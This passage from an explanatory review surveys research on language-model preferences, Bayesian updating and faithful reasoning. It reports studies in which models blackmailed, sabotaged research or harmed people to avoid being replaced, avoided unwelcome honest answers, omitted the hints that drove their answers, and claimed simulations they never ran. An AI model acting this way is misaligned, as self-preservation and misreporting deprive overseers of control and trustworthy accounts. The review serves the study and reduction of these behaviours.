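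In another test, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then used a language model to generate questions that would prompt similar writing. Almost every model preferred these questions to every kind of question that people had actually asked. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Based on the fitted scores, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven.

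A preference can have a source that nobody has noticed. People often complain in writing about boring tasks, and a model that learned from their writing might avoid such tasks too. Models may prefer the questions composed for them because those questions call for text that they produce readily anyway. Avoiding unwelcome answers looks like a proxy goal. If the people who rate a model's answers mark down unpleasant truths, training could favour a model that avoids telling them. Wang and colleagues could not test explanations like these because they lacked versions of the models from before the later stages of training.

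### Does a model work harder for what it prefers?

A model that prefers one outcome to another when asked might do nothing to bring about the preferred outcome when not asked. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or religions, saving different animals, and adopting different policies. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices.

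The same models then entered writing competitions, in which they wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which entry was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised. Other comparisons tested whether anything else in the prompt affected the quality of the writing. A win rate of 50 per cent means no difference.

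| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a less preferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try hard, against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models could clearly have written better entries, and the judges could tell better entries from worse ones. But the promise of a preferred outcome made no detectable difference for any of the seven models on any of the four tasks. A small effect remains possible. On grant summaries, for example, the preferred outcome won 53.8 per cent of the time, with an interval extending up to 58.3 per cent.

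An agent might try equally hard for a preferred outcome and a less preferred one, so comparing the two is not the best test of motivation. Suppose taking extra care over a contest entry raises an agent's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, but lowers its utility by 0.2 units. If the promised outcome is worth 10 units, the extra care adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit of expected utility. If the outcome is worth 4, it adds 0.4. Both gains exceed 0.2, so the agent will take the same care each time, and its entries will be equally good.

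A model that is motivated by an outcome should take less care when nothing depends on winning. Zhou and Ackerman therefore also compared entries written for a promised outcome with entries written for no outcome. Outcomes with higher fitted utilities still did not lead to better writing, even when the promised outcome was saving 1,000 lives. Reasoning did not help on the essay task, the only one on which they tried it. This is much stronger evidence that the fitted utilities were not working as incentives.

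The models might still have cared about the outcomes but not believed the sponsor's promise. If the agent in the example thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the promise is real, its expected gain from extra care is 0.01 for the better outcome and 0.004 for the worse one, and neither justifies the effort. We could not then infer its preferences from its behaviour, as with the drone that left a pizza on the motorway.

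The models took some account of the promises, since they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. An agent that did not believe in the sponsor would have no reason to do this. But developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and writing a weaker entry may be a milder form of refusal. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because they expected models to have had such training, not because each model had ranked them low.

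The figure of 76.8 per cent shows that the test can detect better writing, but not that instructions motivate a model more than rewards do. An instruction to try hard tells the model to produce a different kind of text, and the model may simply be following it. The models responded partly by writing more, which the judges liked.

Fitted preferences seem to predict some behaviour outside the original test. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found models' preferences reflected in their donation advice and in which requests they refused, but got mixed or no results for task performance. Advising and refusing are similar to choosing, so this fits the results of the writing competition.

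Zhou and Ackerman infer that preferences which look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. This eases the worry that a model which ranks one nationality above another will quietly work to benefit the one it prefers. But if a government asked the model to decide which applicants receive aid, the model could do harm just by choosing as it did in the test.

Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments concern agents that try to bring about the outcomes they prefer. If a model ranks outcomes only when asked, its ranking gives it no reason to gather resources or resist being switched off. One could still fit a utility function over whole histories to this behaviour, but only after observing it.

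Zhou and Ackerman could not afford to test the latest frontier models, and they tested only writing. In a stronger experiment, researchers would actually donate the promised money and let the agent check that they had. They could give it access to a charity's accounts, so that it could see donations arrive after earlier wins, and change only which cause receives the money. If the agent's work was still no better than when no money was at stake, disbelief in the donations would be a poor explanation.

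## Testing whether language models respond to reasons and evidence

If an agent did better work once it could see the donations arrive, we would learn that it wanted the money to go to that cause. We still wouldn't know whether it had a reason for wanting this, or whether it would change its mind if the charity turned out to be a fraud. The classical standard concerns how an agent arrives at its beliefs and aims, so correct answers and consistent choices cannot show that the agent meets it.

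Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, distinguish judging an agent's output from judging the process behind it, and note that output is often easier to assess because we can see behaviour. The reasoning a language model writes out before it answers is also output, and the model could produce it without relying on it. Researchers therefore change something that should affect the answer, such as a piece of evidence, or something that should not, such as the wording, and check whether the answer changes.

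### Do probabilities move as the evidence requires?

Belief is the easiest place to start, because Bayes' rule often gives a right answer. Suppose a coding agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a fault is in a program's tax module. It runs a check that fails 80 per cent of the time if the fault is there and 20 per cent of the time if it is elsewhere. If the check fails, the agent's probability should rise to

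0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38,

or about 63 per cent. An agent that answers 80 per cent has ignored its starting estimate, and one that answers 35 per cent has made too little of the check.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested language models on problems of this kind about fictional proteins, so that the models could not rely on memorized answers. A model had to work out which of eight classes a protein belonged to, given a starting probability for each class, a full account of how the experiments worked, and the results so far.

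None of the five models in the main test could do this accurately when they had to answer immediately. The newer ones often picked the right class but gave it too much or too little probability, and the weaker ones did no better than guessing. By the last experiment, the probability the models gave the true class was at least 30 percentage points lower than that given by a program that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. The three models that could reason before answering were nearly exact when they did so, and their remaining mistakes were in arithmetic.

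In a harder version, no formula gave the answer, so a model needed to run a simulation. Models that could not run one identified the need for it, but sometimes gave results for simulations they had not run. When Filbry and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro write and run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

Agreement with Bayes' rule can also be too easy to achieve. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares the final probabilities that GPT-4o and Claude gave with those implied by their own earlier estimates, and finds a good match, as an earlier study had found for people. But in more than 95 per cent of cases the models had treated the evidence as impossible unless the hypothesis was true. Such evidence should lead to certainty whatever the earlier probability, so the match shows little about how the models weigh ordinary evidence.

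People who change their minds usually keep the new belief for a while. Filbry and colleagues tested whether language models do the same by asking three of them for the probabilities of related future events. The answers should follow the rules of probability. For example, a film cannot be more likely to score at least 95 per cent with critics than at least 90. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half the sets of answers broke the rule when each question came in a separate conversation, and a bookmaker could have exploited the inconsistencies. When the questions came in a single conversation, the rate fell to one in ten for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in thirty for Gemma 4. These models can apply the rules of probability to numbers in the same conversation, but a probability they give in one conversation is a poor guide to what they will answer in the next.

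### Updates that we could have predicted

Researchers can also test updating on questions whose answers nobody knows. Before the coding agent runs its check, it should think a failure is 38 per cent likely. A failure would raise its estimate to about 63 per cent, and a pass would lower it to about 10 per cent. Weighted by the probability of each result, these average 30 per cent, which is the agent's current estimate. If the agent expected its estimate to rise on average, it should already have raised it.

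*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a model's current opinion predicts the direction of its next change. A score of zero means the current opinion does not predict the change. The researchers gave six models forecasting questions, posts from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and scientific papers with their reviews. Another model then read a probability from each step of the reasoning. The score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, so the models tended to move towards whatever they already favoured. On the forum posts it averaged about 0.1. At that rate, a belief at 80 per cent will gain about 4 percentage points more per step than one at 40 per cent. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall.

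However, predictable changes do not always break Bayes' rule. A cautious forecaster might give 60 per cent to events that happen nine times in ten, and 40 per cent to events that happen one time in ten. Evidence will usually raise her 60 per cent estimates and lower her 40 per cent ones. An outside observer could predict this even if she handles every piece of evidence correctly. In He and colleagues' forecasting questions, higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, which we would not expect if the models had merely been too cautious at first. We cannot check this for the forum posts, because they have no agreed answers.

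Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, later found the opposite tendency when they had five newer models choose batches of experiments in searches for better proteins, reactions and materials. The models overreacted to new results, so beliefs that had risen tended to fall back. The first results changed their beliefs about three times as much as later ones did.

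Akke and colleagues also corrected an error in the earlier method. Suppose a model stays 50 per cent sure of something, but the judge estimates its confidence at 60 per cent at one step and 50 at the next. The model then appears to be correcting an overreaction, although its belief never changed. Akke and colleagues still found overreaction after correcting for this error. The same error would have lowered He and colleagues' scores, so it does not explain why those scores were positive.

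The two results are compatible, because He and colleagues studied models reasoning about information they already had, while Akke and colleagues kept giving them new data. A model might become more confident in an opinion as it reasons without new data, yet still overreact to the next result. The models and tasks also differed, so we would need to run both tests on the same models to be sure.

### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

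A model's written reasoning may look sound and still leave out what produced the answer. To test for this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches from A to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that earlier models often followed such hints without mentioning them.

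Current models have been trained to reason at length, which might have made them more open about this. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that reasoning models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases according to one automatic judge, and in 82.6 per cent according to another. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent. The two judges' figures differed most, by 43 points, for hints that invited the model to agree with the user. Both judges ranked the models in much the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates.

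When a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, we can be less sure that it left out a cause of the answer in a single run than across many. Suppose a model picks B in 10 of 100 runs without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it. The hint accounts for about 50 of those 60 choices, so if the reasoning never mentions the hint, it has left out a cause. But the model would probably have picked B in the other 10 runs anyway, and we cannot tell which runs those are.

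The written steps may still affect the answer when they omit the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a hint could work. It might lead the model to accept one illogical step it would otherwise have rejected, or it might slightly bias many steps. In both cases the hint changes the answer by changing the reasoning. To find out how a hint works, researchers can stop the reasoning at different points, have the model continue many times from each, and see where B becomes likely. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint.

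Following the hint may be reasonable, because a professor's opinion is evidence. But leaving the hint out of the written reasoning matters to anyone who uses that reasoning to check the answer. If the hospital's coding agent removes a charge because of a manager's note but explains that it did so because two dates matched, the staff will check the dates and not the note.

### Changes that should and should not matter

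An agent that responds to reasons should change its choice when a relevant reason changes and keep it when only the wording does. Many models change their choices even when only the wording changes. As we saw, reversing the order of two stories often changed how a model ranked moral principles. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), nine models judged moral conflicts in English or Chinese. On one collection of stories, changing only the story's language reversed 12 to 28 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model. Some of these verdicts might have changed if the researchers had asked again in the same language. A story in Chinese may also suggest a setting with different customs, which could be a relevant reason.

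Irrelevant details can have a similar effect. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that telling models to ignore such details did not reliably help. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect in clear cases but did not remove it. The researchers found that models sometimes connected the distracting detail to the dilemma in their reasoning, so more reasoning can lead a model to treat an irrelevant detail as a reason.

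It is harder to test whether models respond to moral reasons that do matter, because people disagree about which reasons those are. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varies features known to change people's verdicts, including how closely the people in a story are related. A model that judges a man more harshly for abandoning his brother than for abandoning a stranger may be responding to a special duty, or may have picked up a human bias. A researcher has to decide which of these it would be before running the test.

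### Training on explained principles

Some developers now try to teach models the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Anthropic has written a constitution that sets out the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), its researchers conclude that showing a model the desired behaviour is not enough, and that it must learn why the behaviour makes sense. Li, Wichers and colleagues, who also worked with Anthropic, write in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) that they want models to do "the right thing for the right reasons".

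Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could serve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the model in the examples also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, although the model made the same decision in both sets of examples.

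The researchers got a further improvement from conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations worked as well as the largest set of temptation examples with about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the model in them is never tempted. The benefit depended on the quality of the advice. When they left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of misconduct rose to 19 per cent.

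Li and colleagues separated the effect of reasons from that of behaviour more cleanly. They trained two copies of a model on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before that, they trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by the value of affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper transport and art, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The cheese preferences fitted more than one goal, as did reaching the coin at the end of every level in CoinRun, and the explanations influenced which goal the model learned.

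The method also worked on a more serious problem. The researchers put models in charge of a company's email, which included messages indicating that the models might be replaced, and gave them the chance to do harm to prevent it. Training on the explanatory documents and then on examples cut the rate of misconduct from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Training on examples with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it only to 48 and 14 per cent. With enough of these examples, however, the second model did nearly as well without the documents.

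Li and colleagues started from five bare rules and added either an explanation of each rule or a longer list of detailed rules. Both additions improved behaviour, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. One model did this 20 per cent of the time with bare rules, 12 per cent with extra rules and 2 per cent with explanations.

In these tests a developer evaluated its own methods, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test. The results are still good evidence that explanations affect how a model behaves in new situations, but weaker evidence that the model judges the quality of those explanations. Both explanations of the cheese preferences affected behaviour, and an agent that adopts whichever reason its training documents give may just have acquired a broader goal.

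### Imperfect reasoning or the form of reasoning

On one reading of this evidence, language models reason, but imperfectly. Like people, they make arithmetic mistakes, overreact to new data and overlook some of the influences on their answers. This fits the finding that they update much better when they have space to work through a problem and can run code. On another, they reproduce the form of reasoning found in human writing, which would explain why a model might report a simulation it never ran.

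Some findings fit both views. The models Akke and colleagues tested discussed exploring new options in 92 per cent of their reasoning, but their stated intention to explore had little or no connection with how much new ground they covered. Their choices followed their intentions more closely when the researchers gave them a statistical tool and removed the list of past results from the prompt. Akke and colleagues concluded that the models had meant to explore but lacked the ability, although the original mismatch looks like empty talk. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models came close to Bayesian updating by default, but when told to update in a biased way, they shifted their beliefs about as far as the theory of that bias predicts. Following Bayes' rule may thus be one of several styles they can adopt, although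 a skilled human actor could also adopt different styles and still reason well for herself.

We can separate the two readings by editing the coding agent's written reasoning. Suppose we change the probability that the check fails when the fault is in the tax module from 80 per cent to 40. If the agent relies on this reasoning, its answer should drop from 63 per cent to about 46. If it still answers 63, its answer didn't depend on the reasoning.

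In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) interfered with a model's internal activity instead. The model recommended flights to a user over five rounds and had to infer from the user's choices whether price, stops, duration or departure time mattered to them. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. One version of the model had learned from the users' true choices, and it agreed with a program that followed Bayes' rule 69 per cent of the time. Another had learned from that program's recommendations and agreed with it 84 per cent of the time. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either version.

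The researchers could read estimates of the user's preferences from the activity in the middle of both networks. When they inserted a different estimate into the network trained on the program, its recommendations changed somewhat. Moving its estimates into the other network improved that network's recommendations, but they were still worse than those of the network trained on the program. The estimates therefore partly determined the recommendations, which mere imitation of Bayesian answers would not require. But more accurate estimates did not reliably come with better recommendations, so other things in the network must have mattered too.

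We could test aims in a similar way. Suppose the documents about cheese had explained that cheap food is good because more people can have it. We could then tell the model that it is choosing for a party where every cheese is free and there is plenty for everyone. If the reason guides its choice, it should no longer favour cream cheese over Brie. If it has only learned to favour things that are usually cheap, it will still choose cream cheese.
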